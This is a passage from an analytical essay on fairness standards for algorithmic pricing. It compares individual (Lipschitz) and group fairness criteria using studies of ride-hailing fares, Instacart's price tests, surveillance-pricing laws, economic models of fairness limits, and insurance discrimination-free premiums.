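The protection that the Lipschitz condition gives a group depends on how far its members are from everyone else under the metric. A lender can at least measure distance by the chance of repayment, but the online seller has no such obvious measure. Some researchers also doubt that individual fairness is the right standard for the seller's prices.

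Chen and colleagues, who study sellers that must learn what customers will pay, write that individual fairness might not suit pricing because "society is more interested in protecting different customer groups". They present this as a belief and offer little evidence. They also say they are not trying to settle which definition of fairness is best for pricing, on which researchers have not agreed. They chose a group standard because it is easy to understand, had been well received in their field, and leads to an interesting mathematical problem.

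As an argument, their belief needs three premises:

- The harm that a rule on prices should prevent is a gap between groups.
- The Lipschitz condition does not prevent that gap.
- A limit on the gap between groups does prevent it.

The cases that Chen and colleagues cite give mixed support to the premise about harm. In one, Amazon charged people who discussed DVDs on the website DVDTalk over 40% more for DVDs than it charged other customers, then apologized and refunded 6,896 people. DVD enthusiasts are not a protected group. In another, American lenders approved Black and Hispanic applicants for car loans 1.5 percentage points less often than other applicants, even after researchers controlled for creditworthiness. This gap between groups is also a difference in how lenders treated similar individuals, so the Lipschitz condition would forbid it if the metric measured creditworthiness.

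### Willingness to pay and cost of service

Whether the Lipschitz condition prevents a gap in prices depends on what the seller's metric compares. Suppose it compares willingness to pay, and let w(x) be the most that customer x would pay, in dollars. If the seller charges everyone exactly that amount, then

|p(x) − p(y)| = |w(x) − w(y)| = d(x, y),

and the condition holds for every pair of customers with λ = 1. The seller takes all that each customer was prepared to give, and no customer has a complaint under the condition. If members of group A would pay $100 on average and members of group B would pay $80, group A pays $20 more on average.

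Real sellers can only estimate willingness to pay, but that doesn't necessarily change the result. In a common model, a customer's willingness to pay is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some maximum g. If the product costs c, the expected profit from a price p is (p − c)(1 − p/g), which is highest at p = (g + c)/2. Since the customer's average willingness to pay is g/2, the most profitable price is that average plus half the cost. If two customers cost the same to serve but their averages differ by $20, their prices also differ by $20, so the condition with λ = 1 again allows the seller to charge the most profitable prices.

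A regulator could set λ at 0.5, which would limit the price difference between those two customers to $10. But it would still have to explain why willingness to pay should count as a relevant difference. One defense is that richer people tend to be willing to pay more, so poorer people get lower prices. But someone with no car and no shop nearby may be willing to pay a great deal for a grocery delivery because she has no alternative.

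Suppose the metric instead compares what customers cost to serve, so that equal costs mean equal prices. If costs have the same distribution in both groups, the Earthmover distance between the groups is zero, and so is the largest possible gap in their average prices. If everyone in A costs $10 to serve and everyone in B costs $14, then with λ = 1, customers in B can be charged up to $4 more. With this metric, the Lipschitz condition prevents any gap in average prices that doesn't come from costs.

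Equal prices can also harm the group that was paying less. Suppose a product costs $60 to supply to any customer. Group A has 200 customers who would each pay up to $100. Group B has 100 customers, half of whom would pay up to $90 and half up to $80.

| | Buyers in A | Buyers in B | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 for A, $80 for B | 200 | 100 | $10,000 |
| $80 for everyone | 200 | 100 | $6,000 |
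| $90 for everyone | 200 | 50 | $7,500 |
| $100 for everyone | 200 | 0 | $8,000 |

If the seller has to charge everyone the same price, it chooses $100. Group A saves nothing, and nobody in group B buys the product. The outcome depends on the sizes of the groups. If A had only 100 members, the seller would choose $90, which would save each member of A $10 but still exclude half of B.

A strict limit on the gap between the groups' average prices would have the same effect here as the cost metric. It would prevent the gap, as the argument requires, although the rule that Chen and colleagues study only shrinks the gap to a chosen fraction. But it wouldn't restrict price differences within a group. A seller could satisfy it by charging half of each group $60 and the other half $140, for no reason.

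### Ride fares in Chicago

Chen and colleagues also cite a study of ride-hailing that better supports their belief. *Disparate Impact of Artificial Intelligence Bias in Ridehailing Economy's Price Discrimination Algorithms* (Pandey and Caliskan, 2020) used trip records that Chicago requires ride-hailing companies to disclose. The records covered 100.7 million trips between November 2018 and September 2019, most of them with Uber or Lyft. The researchers removed shared rides and incomplete records, which left about 68 million trips. They then calculated the average fare per mile for each census tract, a neighborhood of roughly 1,200 to 8,000 people, and compared it with census figures on the residents.

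For race, they split the tracts at a given non-white share of the population and expressed the difference in average fares between the two groups in standard deviations. They repeated this for cut-offs across the whole range and took a weighted average. In the table below, a positive number means that fares per mile were higher where more residents had the trait. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Numbers in parentheses are not statistically significant.

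| Residents' trait | Ride-hailing, pickup | Ride-hailing, drop-off | Taxi, pickup | Taxi, drop-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not white | 0.22 | 0.32 | (−0.18) | (−0.07) |
| Below the poverty line | 0.19 | 0.28 | (−0.01) | (−0.05) |
| Older than 40 | −0.66 | −0.69 | (0.04) | −0.52 |
| High school education or less | −0.24 | (−0.15) | (−0.05) | −0.41 |
| Not US citizens | (0.10) | (0.07) | (0.02) | (−0.04) |

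Ride-hailing fares were somewhat higher in neighborhoods with more non-white residents and more poverty, while taxi fares showed no such pattern. The largest difference was by age, with higher fares in neighborhoods with younger residents.

The records don't identify riders, so the study can't show that Black passengers paid more than white ones. It also can't fully explain the gap. Trips ending in poorer and less white neighborhoods took longer per mile, and the companies charge for time. Demand was lower there, which should have reduced prices, but there may also have been fewer drivers. Pandey and Caliskan suggest that drivers avoid some of these areas, or that company bonuses draw them elsewhere. They couldn't test this because the companies don't publish data on driver supply.

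Trip length could matter too. One Chicago taxi company charges $3.25 plus $2.25 a mile, or $5.50 a mile for a one-mile trip and $2.90 a mile for a five-mile trip. A neighborhood where people take short trips would therefore look expensive even if everyone paid by the same formula. The taxi results count somewhat against this explanation, since taxi fares also include a fixed charge but showed no link with race or poverty.

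If a fare depends only on the route, the time and the local supply of drivers, two people who request the same ride at the same moment pay the same. Under a metric based on those features, the fares could satisfy the Lipschitz condition even if passengers in poor neighborhoods paid more. Passengers couldn't discover this by comparing fares for the same trip, so we need to compare fares between neighborhoods.

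But Das and colleagues cite the same study as a reason to examine fairness in pricing, and they chose a Lipschitz rule. They argue that when a seller puts people with similar features into different segments, those people will compare prices and find the difference unfair. Their rule could limit the Chicago gap if a regulator chose the metric for that purpose. For example, the regulator could treat two trips of the same length and duration as alike, whether they start downtown or in Austin, a Chicago neighborhood where 95% of residents are not white.

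### Instacart's price tests

A more recent audit, Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), found large price differences between individuals but no clear gap between groups. In this joint project with Consumer Reports and More Perfect Union, volunteers used the grocery platform Instacart to fill identical baskets from the same store at the same time. The researchers ran five tests in September 2025 with 437 people, of whom 193 submitted usable records.

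About 74% of the items had more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest difference was 23%. At a Safeway in Seattle, a box of crackers was $3.99 for 8% of shoppers, $4.31 for another 8%, $4.69 for 22% and $4.89 for 62%. The price of a whole basket varied by about 7%, which the researchers extrapolate to $1,200 a year for a household of four.

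The researchers then looked for differences by age, race, gender and income, one at a time and together. The differences were small and not statistically meaningful. The audit could have missed a modest gap because it had fewer than 200 usable volunteers across five stores, and they were not representative of the population. But the result is consistent with what Instacart told the researchers, which was that it assigned customers to prices at random and used no personal or demographic data in these tests, although brands that advertise on the platform may use behavioral data to decide on discounts.

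If Instacart's account is right, the tests satisfied statistical parity, because every group had the same chance of each price. They also satisfied the original Lipschitz condition, which compares people's chances, because every shopper at the Seattle store had the same chance of each price for the crackers, with an expected price of about $4.73. Das and colleagues use a version of the condition that compares prices. If we apply it to the prices that shoppers actually saw, the tests break it for any λ, because two shoppers who were alike in every way could see prices 90 cents apart.

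People objected to Instacart's pricing experiments even though nobody had found a price gap between groups. Instacart ended the program on December 22, 2025, in the same month that the audit appeared (Fortune, 2025). Groundwork Collaborative's *Facing Backlash and FTC Probe, Instacart Ends Pricing Experiments* (2025) attributes the decision to public anger and a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation. The complaint in the audit is that two shoppers can pay different prices for the same box of cereal. This complaint is about individuals, so it counts against the premise that the harm in pricing is a gap between groups.

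### Comparing prices with other people's and with past prices

*Consumer Fairness Concerns and Price Discrimination of Two-Sided Platforms* (Su and Li, 2026) models this kind of objection. In the model, customers with a high willingness to pay dislike paying more than others. If the difference is $20, they react as though their price were higher by a further γ × $20, where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.3, that is an extra $6. A discount for one type of customer therefore drives away some of the other type.

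Companies can still be strongly tempted to set prices by willingness to pay. Su and Li cite an estimate that Netflix could raise its revenue by about 13% by using browsing data to do so. But a platform that also charges sellers loses their fees when a customer leaves, so the more it earns from sellers, the less it will vary its prices for customers. Su and Li think this may explain why the food delivery company Takeaway.com avoids tailored prices while Uber Eats uses them. In their model, this incentive protects the customers who would pay the most, and they need not belong to any legally protected group.

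Customers can only object to price differences they know about. *Personalized Pricing in Social Networks with Individual and Group Fairness Considerations* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2025) assumes that customers compare prices with their neighbors in a social network. A customer who pays more than her neighbors' average becomes less likely to buy, and one who pays less becomes more likely to buy, but by a smaller amount. The seller must also keep the difference between two demographic groups' average prices within a fixed limit. However, individual fairness in this model is only a commercial incentive for the seller, and it does not protect a customer with no connections.

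Earlier researchers had imposed a firm limit on the price difference between any two connected customers, and found that it forced nearly uniform prices in most networks. Suppose that friends' prices may differ by at most $1. Two strangers joined by a chain of six friendships can then pay prices that differ by at most $6. This is a Lipschitz condition in which the distance between two people is the number of links between them. The condition protects people who can find out what others pay, whether or not they are otherwise similar.

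Customers also compare prices with what they or others paid before. Gupta and Kamble cite research showing that shoppers judge prices against past ones and consider an increase unfair if it exceeds what they think the seller's costs justify. (They also tend to underestimate those costs.) Gupta and Kamble's two rules for loans over time also work for prices. If customer x arrives at time t and pays p(x, t), and customer y arrived at an earlier time s, fairness-across-time requires

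|p(x, t) − p(y, s)| ≤ λ · d(x, y).

Fairness-in-hindsight protects only the later customer:

p(x, t) ≤ p(y, s) + λ · d(x, y).

Suppose y paid $80 last month, and λ · d(x, y) is $2. Fairness-across-time allows x to pay between $78 and $82 today, while fairness-in-hindsight allows any price up to $82. For customers at distance zero, fairness-in-hindsight means prices may fall but never rise. A shop with rising costs would have to apply this condition to its markup instead of its price.

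Like the lender that starts with small loans, a seller can start with a high price and lower it later. But few people buy at a high price, so the seller may learn slowly.

Gupta and Kamble considered letting the distance between two customers grow with the time between their purchases, which would make learning easier. They rejected the idea because a firm could treat someone from one group well, later treat a similar person from another group badly, and justify the difference by the delay. They therefore chose the form of their rule about individuals partly to prevent discrimination between groups.

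### Laws on personal data in pricing

Chen and colleagues' 2021 paper on learning demand predates the recent American laws on personalized pricing. Those laws are some evidence of what society wants to protect, and they mostly concern the use of personal data.

New York began by requiring sellers to disclose algorithmic pricing. Its Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act took effect on November 10, 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Law Requiring Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Goes Into Effect* (2025), and exempts insurance. The law firm Proskauer explains that the act applies when an algorithm uses data that someone could reasonably link to a specific consumer or device. The seller must display the notice "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". Another law firm, BCLP, notes that the state can seek $1,000 for each violation without proving harm to any consumer,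 but that consumers cannot sue under the act themselves.

Groundwork Collaborative points out that sellers need not reveal in the notice which data they used or whether the data raised or lowered the price. A customer who reads the notice can't tell whether a similar person paid less, or whether her group pays more on average.

Other measures go further. New Jersey's governor, Mikie Sherrill, signed a ban on surveillance pricing for groceries on July 23, 2026 (ABC7 New York, *New law aims to make groceries more affordable in New Jersey*, 2026). It covers prices based on personal data that sellers collect online or through sensors, cameras and biometric monitoring in stores, according to MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries* (2026). New York's legislature had passed its own ban in June and sent it to Governor Kathy Hochul (Campbell, *NY lawmakers vote to ban ‘surveillance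 pricing,’ but digital price tags survive*, 2026). In November the New York City Council voted overwhelmingly to ban using personal data to offer customers different prices for the same goods and services, according to Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing*.

Federal action has been less steady. In 2024 the FTC ordered eight companies to provide information about personalized pricing, but Groundwork Collaborative reports that the Trump administration shelved the inquiry. A bill introduced in Congress in July 2025 would ban automated systems from setting individual prices based on personal data or behavior, but would exempt loyalty programs.

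A ban on personal data extends the idea of blindness from race and sex to almost everything a seller knows about a customer. If it leads a store to charge everyone the same price at any given time, that price satisfies the Lipschitz condition under every metric, so the groups who shop there also pay the same for each item. But the ban might not have stopped Instacart's tests if the company really assigned prices at random without using personal data.

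The FTC has also considered a standard based on costs. In a 2022 policy statement, it pointed to legislative history suggesting that unfair pricing may include "price discrimination not justified by differences in cost or distribution". That standard is close to the Lipschitz condition with the cost metric.

Other laws do protect specific groups. American credit law lists protected characteristics, and Das and colleagues note that the European Union has banned price discrimination by nationality or residence. Chen and colleagues' belief about society therefore fits lending better than retail, where recent lawmakers have been at least as concerned with individual customers as with groups.

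Rules about personal data can also miss price gaps between neighborhoods. A grocery chain could charge more at its stores in poor areas without knowing anything about the people who shop there. New York's disclosure law exempts some location data that for-hire vehicles use, so fares like those in Chicago might not carry the notice.

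## Ways to define fair prices between groups

Before a regulator can limit the gap between two groups, it has to decide what to compare. Requiring equal prices, the obvious standard, can price out the group that had been paying less, as happened with the product that cost $60 to supply. Cohen, Elmachtoub and Lei (2022), in *Price Discrimination with Fairness Constraints*, propose four measures. They consider a seller with one product and two groups of customers, here called H and L for higher and lower willingness to pay. The seller knows how willingness to pay varies within each group and may charge each group a different price.

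The last column of the table shows how welfare changes as a regulator narrows the gap. Welfare is the seller's profit plus the customers' surplus. The results assume that willingness to pay in each group is spread evenly between zero and some maximum.

| Measure | What the regulator compares | Effect on welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Price | The price each group pays | Rises, but falls below its starting level if the seller gives up on group L |
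| Demand | The share of each group that buys | Falls |
| Consumer surplus | Willingness to pay minus price, averaged over the group, with nonbuyers counted as zero | Always lower than with no limit |
| No-purchase valuation | The average willingness to pay of those who don't buy | Rises |

Each measure addresses a different concern. Price is the relevant measure for New York's 2020 ban on charging men and women different prices for similar goods. A college or a pharmaceutical company may care more about demand, since it wants people from every group to have access. The no-purchase valuation shows how much people who couldn't afford the product wanted it.

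No seller can equalize all four measures unless the two groups have the same average willingness to pay. That average is the sum of three amounts: the average surplus, the price times the share of the group that buys, and the nonbuyers' average willingness to pay times the share that doesn't buy. If the groups matched on all four measures, these three amounts would match, and so would the averages. Even two measures usually conflict. Under the assumption used in the table, the only pair a seller can equalize is price and no-purchase valuation.

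A regulator therefore has to choose one measure, and it need not demand full equality. Let M be the chosen measure and M* its value at the prices the seller would set if there were no limit. The rule is

|M(H) − M(L)| ≤ λ · |M*(H) − M*(L)|.

At λ = 1 the rule changes nothing, and at λ = 0 it requires equality. This λ is a fraction of a gap, whereas in the Lipschitz condition it was a limit on a slope. (Cohen and colleagues write it as 1 − α.)

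### Halving the price gap and closing it

Suppose the groups are the same size and the product costs nothing to supply. Willingness to pay is spread evenly from 0 to 1 in group H and from 0 to 0.6 in group L. At a price p, the share of customers who buy is 1 − p in group H and 1 − p/0.6 in group L. Revenue from each group is highest when the price is half the group's maximum, so the seller charges group H 0.50 and group L 0.30.

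Now let a regulator set λ at 0.5, which allows a gap of 0.10. The seller uses the whole allowance. If group L pays p, group H pays p + 0.10, and total revenue is

(p + 0.10)(0.90 − p) + p(1 − p/0.6),

which is highest at p = 0.3375. The table gives the results for one average customer from each group.

| λ | Price for H | Price for L | Revenue | Consumer surplus | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
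| 1 | 0.5000 | 0.3000 | 0.4000 | 0.2000 | 0.6000 |
| 0.5 | 0.4375 | 0.3375 | 0.3938 | 0.2156 | 0.6094 |
| 0 | 0.3750 | 0.3750 | 0.3750 | 0.2375 | 0.6125 |

Halving the price gap reduces revenue only from 0.400 to 0.394, and welfare rises from 0.600 to 0.609. The number of sales stays the same, because one in 16 members of group L stops buying and one in 16 members of group H starts. Those who stop value the product at between 0.30 and 0.34, while those who start value it at between 0.44 and 0.50, so the product goes to people who value it more. The seller's loss grows with the square of the reduction in the gap, so closing the gap completely reduces revenue by 0.025, four times as much as halving it.

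Group L is worse off, however. When the gap is halved, the share of its members who buy falls from 50% to about 44%, and their average surplus falls from 0.075 to 0.057. Group H gains more than group L loses. A regulator might want this if group H accepts high prices only because its members live far from other lenders or know less about competitors' prices, as Cohen and colleagues suggest can happen. But if group L is simply poorer, limiting the price gap harms the group that most people would want to protect, even though total welfare rises.

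The outcome is worse when the groups differ more in willingness to pay. Suppose willingness to pay in group L goes up only to 0.3. Without a limit, the seller charges 0.50 and 0.15, and welfare is 0.4875. If the seller has to charge everyone the same price, it can earn at most 0.231 while serving both groups, at a price of 0.23. It earns 0.250 by charging 0.50 and selling only to group H, so it does that instead, and welfare falls to 0.375. Group H gains nothing, since it still pays 0.50.

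A slightly looser rule would have had the opposite effect. Under Cohen and colleagues' formula, the seller keeps serving group L as long as λ is above about 0.108. Welfare is 0.534 at λ = 0.11, where the seller charges 0.26 and 0.22, but only 0.375 at λ = 0.10, where it charges everyone 0.50. The best and worst values of λ are nearly equal, and a regulator would need to know both groups' willingness to pay to tell them apart in advance.

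In the same example, the no-purchase measure keeps the seller from shutting out group L. If the seller did so, the nonbuyers in group L would be the whole group, with an average willingness to pay of 0.15. To bring the average for group H's nonbuyers down to 0.15, the seller would have to charge group H only 0.30, which would earn it 0.21. It earns more by charging both groups 0.23, and welfare rises to 0.535. In other cases the seller may still shut out the poorer group under this measure, but welfare still rises.

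The demand measure usually moves prices in the opposite direction, further apart. In both examples half of each group buys at the unrestricted prices, so demand is already equal. But suppose the product costs 0.20 to supply and group L's maximum is again 0.6. The seller then charges 0.60 and 0.40, and 40% of group H and 33% of group L buy. To equalize the shares, it charges 0.625 and 0.375, which widens the price gap from 0.20 to 0.25, and 37.5% of each group buys. Welfare falls from 0.340 to 0.3375, because group L's new buyers value the product less than the members of group H who drop out. Yet group L's average surplus rises from 0.033 to 0.042. A regulator that wants to improve access for the poorer group might well accept this fall in welfare, which is less than 1%.

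Most of these patterns also appeared when Cohen and colleagues tried other demand curves and more than two groups. With more groups, though, shutting one out doesn't always reduce welfare below its starting level. The seller in their model also has no competitors, so nobody else can serve the customers it shuts out.

### Learning demand under a limit

A seller in a new market doesn't know either group's demand curve. It therefore doesn't know how large the unrestricted gap would be, even though the rule allows it a fraction of that gap. Chen and colleagues designed an algorithm that learns demand over T selling periods while obeying the price limit, with high probability, in every one of them. It has three stages:

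1. The seller looks for the best unrestricted price for each group. It starts with a range of possible prices and tests two of them, one third and two thirds of the way along. It then discards the third of the range beyond the price that earned less, and repeats. Both groups pay the same price during these tests, so the limit holds automatically.
2. It estimates the unrestricted gap, subtracts a safety margin and multiplies by λ. Keeping the two groups' prices that far apart, it tries the pair at different levels.
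3. It charges the most profitable pair for all the remaining periods.

Chen and colleagues judge the algorithm by its regret, the revenue it loses compared with a seller that obeys the same limit but knows both demand curves from the start. Without a limit, the best pricing methods keep regret to roughly the square root of T, the number of periods. The algorithm's regret under the limit is of order T^(4/5), ignoring logarithmic factors. For 100,000 periods, the square root is about 316 and T^(4/5) is 10,000.

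The difference comes from the shape of the revenue curve, which is almost flat near its peak. A price that is wrong by a small amount δ loses only about δ² in revenue. Such a small loss is hard to detect in noisy sales data, and it takes about 1/δ⁴ periods of testing to do so. After n periods, the seller's estimate of the best price is therefore still off by about n^(−1/4). Without a limit, this hardly matters, because the flatness that hides the error also makes it cheap. With a limit, the seller has to price away from the peak of each curve, where revenue is no longer flat. An error in the permitted gap now costs revenue in direct proportion to its size. If testing costs about n in total and the error costs n^(−1/4) in each later period, the loss is roughly

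n + T · n^(−1/4).

The two parts are equal when n = T^(4/5), which gives the result. Chen and colleagues also proved that when λ is strictly between 0 and 1, no algorithm that reliably obeys the limit can do better than this order for every pair of demand curves.

A seller can learn more easily under a fixed dollar limit, because it knows the permitted price gap from the first day. Chen and colleagues sketch a simple method with regret of order T^(2/3) over T periods, or about 2,150 when T is 100,000. Other researchers have achieved regret of order T^(1/2) for demand curves of a known form. If the regulator limits the gap in demand instead of price, no seller can guarantee compliance at first, because it can't predict how many people will buy. In that case, Chen and colleagues replace the strict limit with a penalty for exceeding it.

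Another drawback of the relative limit for a regulator is that it allows larger price gaps to sellers that want larger ones. At λ = 0.5, a seller that would like a gap of $40 may keep $20 of it, while one that would like a gap of $4 may keep only $2. Chen and colleagues defend the limit partly because it reflects what compliance costs the seller, which they think regulators should consider. They rejected a simpler rule that caps the gap as a percentage of the lower price. But a regulator could check that rule by looking at the two prices, whereas the relative limit requires it to know what the seller would have charged without the limit.

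### Equal price distributions

So far each group has paid a single price. A seller with detailed data can set a different price for every customer, so a regulator has to compare each group's whole distribution of prices. Strack and Yang (*Non-Discriminatory Personalized Pricing*, 2025) study a seller that knows exactly what each customer would pay and what each costs to serve. Their rule requires statistical parity in prices among customers who cost the same to serve.

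Strack and Yang proved that the seller can find its best prices by pairing customers from one group with customers from the other and charging both members of a pair the same price. The difficult part is choosing the pairs. Within a pair, the best price is either the lower willingness to pay, at which both customers buy, or the higher one, at which only one does.

In an example with three customers from each group, all of whom cost nothing to serve, the best pairs are L1 with H3, L2 with H1, and L3 with H2.

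| Customer | Would pay | Price under equal price distributions | Price under equal outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $10 | $100 (doesn't buy) | $10 |
| L2 | $40 | $30 | $40 |
| L3 | $60 | $60 | $60 |
| H1 | $30 | $30 | $10 |
| H2 | $70 | $60 | $40 |
| H3 | $100 | $100 | $60 |
| **Total** | **$310** | **$280 in revenue** | **$220 in revenue** |

Each group faces prices of $30, $60 and $100, so the rule holds. The seller still collects $280 of the $310 that the customers are willing to pay in total. The best single price, $60, would have brought in only $180.

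The seller does this by quoting L1 $100, which it knows she won't pay, so that it can charge H3 $100. The tactic resembles the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a firm satisfies parity by selecting the wrong members of a group. The Lipschitz condition would forbid it. If distance is the difference in cost, all six customers are alike and must be quoted the same price. If distance is the difference in willingness to pay, and prices may differ by no more than that, the prices for L1 and L2 may differ by at most $30, but they differ by $70.

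The general solution follows the same pattern. Customers with the lowest willingness to pay don't buy, those with the highest pay the most they are willing to, and only some of those in the middle keep any surplus. In one of Strack and Yang's examples, with equal groups and no costs, the seller keeps at least 95% of what the product is worth to customers, compared with less than 40% under its best single price. Members of larger groups keep less surplus, because the seller has more reason to fit its prices to them.

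If enough people in group L wouldn't buy even at cost, the rule may not protect anybody. Suppose the product costs $20 to supply. Two members of group L would pay at most $10 and one would pay up to $50, while the three members of group H would pay up to $10, $50 and $90. The seller quotes $90 to one of the $10 customers in L and to the $90 customer in H, and quotes $50 to the $50 customer in each group. The remaining customer in each group would pay only $10, so the seller can quote them both the same price, at any level above $10. Everyone who buys then pays the most they are willing to pay, and the distributions of quoted prices in the two groups still match.

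A stricter rule requires equal outcomes, meaning that the groups must match in the prices they see and in what they buy and pay. Quoting L1 a price she won't accept no longer helps the seller, because a refusal in group L would need a matching refusal at the same price in group H. The seller now pairs customers in order of willingness to pay and charges each pair the lower amount, so everybody buys (last column of the table). Group H's total surplus rises from $10 to $90, but group L's falls from $10 to zero.

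Strack and Yang proved that, in general, the stricter rule never increases group L's surplus and never reduces group H's. They see this as a warning that stronger protection can hurt a disadvantaged group. The warning depends on measuring welfare by surplus. L1 has no surplus in either case, but under the stricter rule she has the product, which would matter a good deal if the product were a medicine.

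### Where in the software to apply the limit

Pricing software usually estimates demand from past sales and then finds the most profitable prices for that estimate. In *Learning Fair Demand Models*, Elmachtoub, Kim and Tan (2026) compare the effects of imposing fairness at each step. A firm can keep its best estimate of demand if it imposes fairness when setting prices. If it instead imposes fairness when estimating demand, it accepts a model that fits the data slightly less well but whose most profitable prices satisfy the fairness limit. Its sales staff can then keep maximizing profit without considering fairness.

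The researchers tested both methods with a Swedish survey that asked people whether they would buy a vaccine against tick-borne encephalitis at a randomly chosen price. They used answers from 1,151 people and compared those with incomes above and below 20,000 kronor. To know the true demand, they fitted a model to the survey and generated new answers from it, so the results are partly simulated. The table shows changes in profit and consumer surplus compared with no limit.

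| Limit | Step | Profit, gap cut by 40% | Surplus, gap cut by 40% | Profit, gap closed | Surplus, gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Estimating demand | −0.7% | +11.4% | −0.7% | +6.9% |
| Price | Setting prices | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | −0.1% |
| Demand | Estimating demand | −10.9% | −42.6% | −6.9% | +11.3% |
| Demand | Setting prices | 0.0% | −0.1% | −0.4% | −0.2% |

For the price measure, customers did better when the firm applied the limit while estimating demand rather than later. Elmachtoub and colleagues proved that with a small limit and two groups with linear demand, both groups pay less when the firm applies the limit at this earlier stage. The proof assumes that the groups have the same market size and faced similar prices in the data.

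For demand, the paper concludes that applying the limit when setting prices is better for profit, surplus and welfare. In the survey data, this holds until the firm closes the gap completely. Applying the limit while estimating demand then raises customer surplus by 11% and welfare by about 1%, while applying it when setting prices slightly lowers both. The jump in surplus from −43% to +11% suggests that the effects of changing the demand model are hard to predict.

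Equalizing prediction error between groups is a common approach in machine learning, but it can harm customers when used for pricing. If demand is harder to predict in one group, the firm can equalize the errors only by making its model of the other group worse. It can overstate how strongly that group reacts to prices, which leads to lower prices, or understate it, which leads to higher ones. Both give the same error, and standard software returns one of them without regard to its effect on customers. With the vaccine data, fully equalizing the errors reduced consumer surplus by about 8% and did not increase profit.

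Elmachtoub and colleagues also tested a cap on the highest price any individual pays. The strictest cap, applied when setting prices, raised consumer surplus by 33% and reduced the firm's profit by 5%. Limits on the gap between groups had almost no effect when applied at the same step. If customers' main problem is that prices are too high, a price cap helps them more directly than a limit on differences between groups.

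### Expected claims as the measure of similarity

Insurers have a stronger reason to charge different prices, because some customers are likely to cost them more than others. A premium equal to expected claims is actuarially fair. Insurers usually measure the distance between two customers as the difference in their expected claims. With this distance, actuarially fair premiums satisfy the Lipschitz condition with a slope of 1, no matter how much more one group pays than another.

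The opposing view, solidarity, is that insurance exists to share losses, and that people at high risk through no fault of their own should not bear the full cost. *α-Fair Insurance Pricing* cites research suggesting that the public prefers a compromise in which some policyholders subsidize others, as long as premiums broadly follow risk.

European law applies the principle of solidarity to sex. A 2004 directive barred insurers from using sex to calculate premiums, but let member states make exceptions where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. In the *Test-Achats* case of 2011, the European Court of Justice struck down the exception with effect from December 21, 2012. Under new contracts, a man and a woman who are otherwise alike must now pay the same premium, even if their expected claims differ. In effect, the ruling set the distance between them to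 zero in the similarity metric. In the United States, where states regulate insurance, Colorado passed a law in 2021 that bars insurers from discriminating unfairly on the basis of several protected characteristics.

### The discrimination-free premium

An insurer that leaves sex out of the calculation has the same trouble with proxies as the lender. Suppose it covers 100 sports cars, 80 of them driven by men, and 100 small cars, 20 driven by men. Expected annual claims are $400 for a woman in a small car. Being a man adds $200, and so does driving a sports car.

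| Premium | Man, sports car | Woman, sports car | Man, small car | Woman, small car | Average man | Average woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actuarially fair | $800 | $600 | $600 | $400 | $760 | $440 |
| Blind to sex | $760 | $760 | $440 | $440 | $696 | $504 |
| Discrimination-free | $700 | $700 | $500 | $500 | $660 | $540 |
| Flat | $600 | $600 | $600 | $600 | $600 | $600 |

The blind premium is the average claim for each type of car. It differs by $320 between the two types, although the car itself accounts for only $200. The other $120 arises because a sports car suggests that the driver is a man. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) calls this proxy discrimination.

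In earlier work, Lindholm and others had proposed the discrimination-free premium as a remedy. Let μ(x, s) be the expected claims of a person with permitted traits x and sex s. Both premiums average μ over the two sexes, but with different weights:

blind premium = Σ μ(x, s) · P(s | x)

discrimination-free premium = Σ μ(x, s) · P(s)

The blind premium uses the share of men among drivers of the same type of car, while the discrimination-free premium uses one share for everybody, here 50%. The type of car can then affect the premium only through its own effect on claims. To calculate the discrimination-free premium, the insurer has to know the sex of at least some of its customers, even though it may not use sex to distinguish between them.

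The discrimination-free premium also satisfies the Lipschitz condition if the metric leaves out the effect of sex. The distance between drivers of the two types of car is then $200, and their premiums differ by the same amount. Under the blind premium, the difference is larger than the condition allows. The average man still pays $120 more than the average woman under the discrimination-free premium, because men are more likely to drive sports cars.

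### Three group criteria that a fair premium can fail

That remaining gap violates statistical parity, and a premium free of proxies can fail other group criteria too. Lindholm and colleagues consider the three most common:

- Independence is another name for statistical parity.
- Separation requires parity only among people who turn out to have the same claims.
- Sufficiency requires that, among people who pay the same premium, claims have the same distribution in every group.

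They constructed an example in which the right premium seems indisputable. Each policyholder has two permitted traits. The first determines expected claims, and the second affects only how widely claims vary. The protected trait has no effect of its own on claims, but it has a correlation of 0.1 with the first permitted trait and 0.9 with the second. The insurer charges everyone their expected claims. Knowing the protected trait wouldn't change anybody's premium, so inferring it from a proxy wouldn't either.

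This premium fails all three criteria. It fails independence because the first trait, which sets the premium, is correlated with the protected one. It fails separation because that correlation remains among people with the same claims. It fails sufficiency because people who pay the same premium can differ in the second trait, so their claims vary more widely in some groups than in others. The last failure seems the least troubling, because people who pay the same premium have the same average claims whatever their protected trait, and the premium is meant to cover average claims.

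Lindholm and colleagues object most strongly to independence. Suppose a second insurer has customers among whom the first permitted trait is uncorrelated with the protected one. That insurer could use the trait freely, while the first insurer could not, although the trait predicts claims equally well for both. They argue that this would distort the market and conflict with European Commission guidelines, which let insurers use genuine risk factors even if they are correlated with sex.

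They go too far in adding that the first insurer could charge only a flat premium. It could base premiums on 0.9 times the first trait minus 0.1 times the second. In their example, this combination is independent of the protected trait and still captures about 99% of the variation in expected claims, so the insurer would lose very little accuracy. But to achieve parity, it would treat similar individuals differently, charging people with identical expected claims different premiums because of the second trait, which has no bearing on those claims.

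Competition is also a problem for any premium that departs from expected claims. If one insurer charges all 200 drivers $600, a rival can offer small-car drivers $450 and still cover their average claims of $440. The first insurer is left with the sports-car drivers, who cost it $760 each. The discrimination-free premium has the same weakness to a lesser degree, since small-car drivers pay $500. Such a rule can last only if every insurer in the market must follow it.

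### Limits within a risk class

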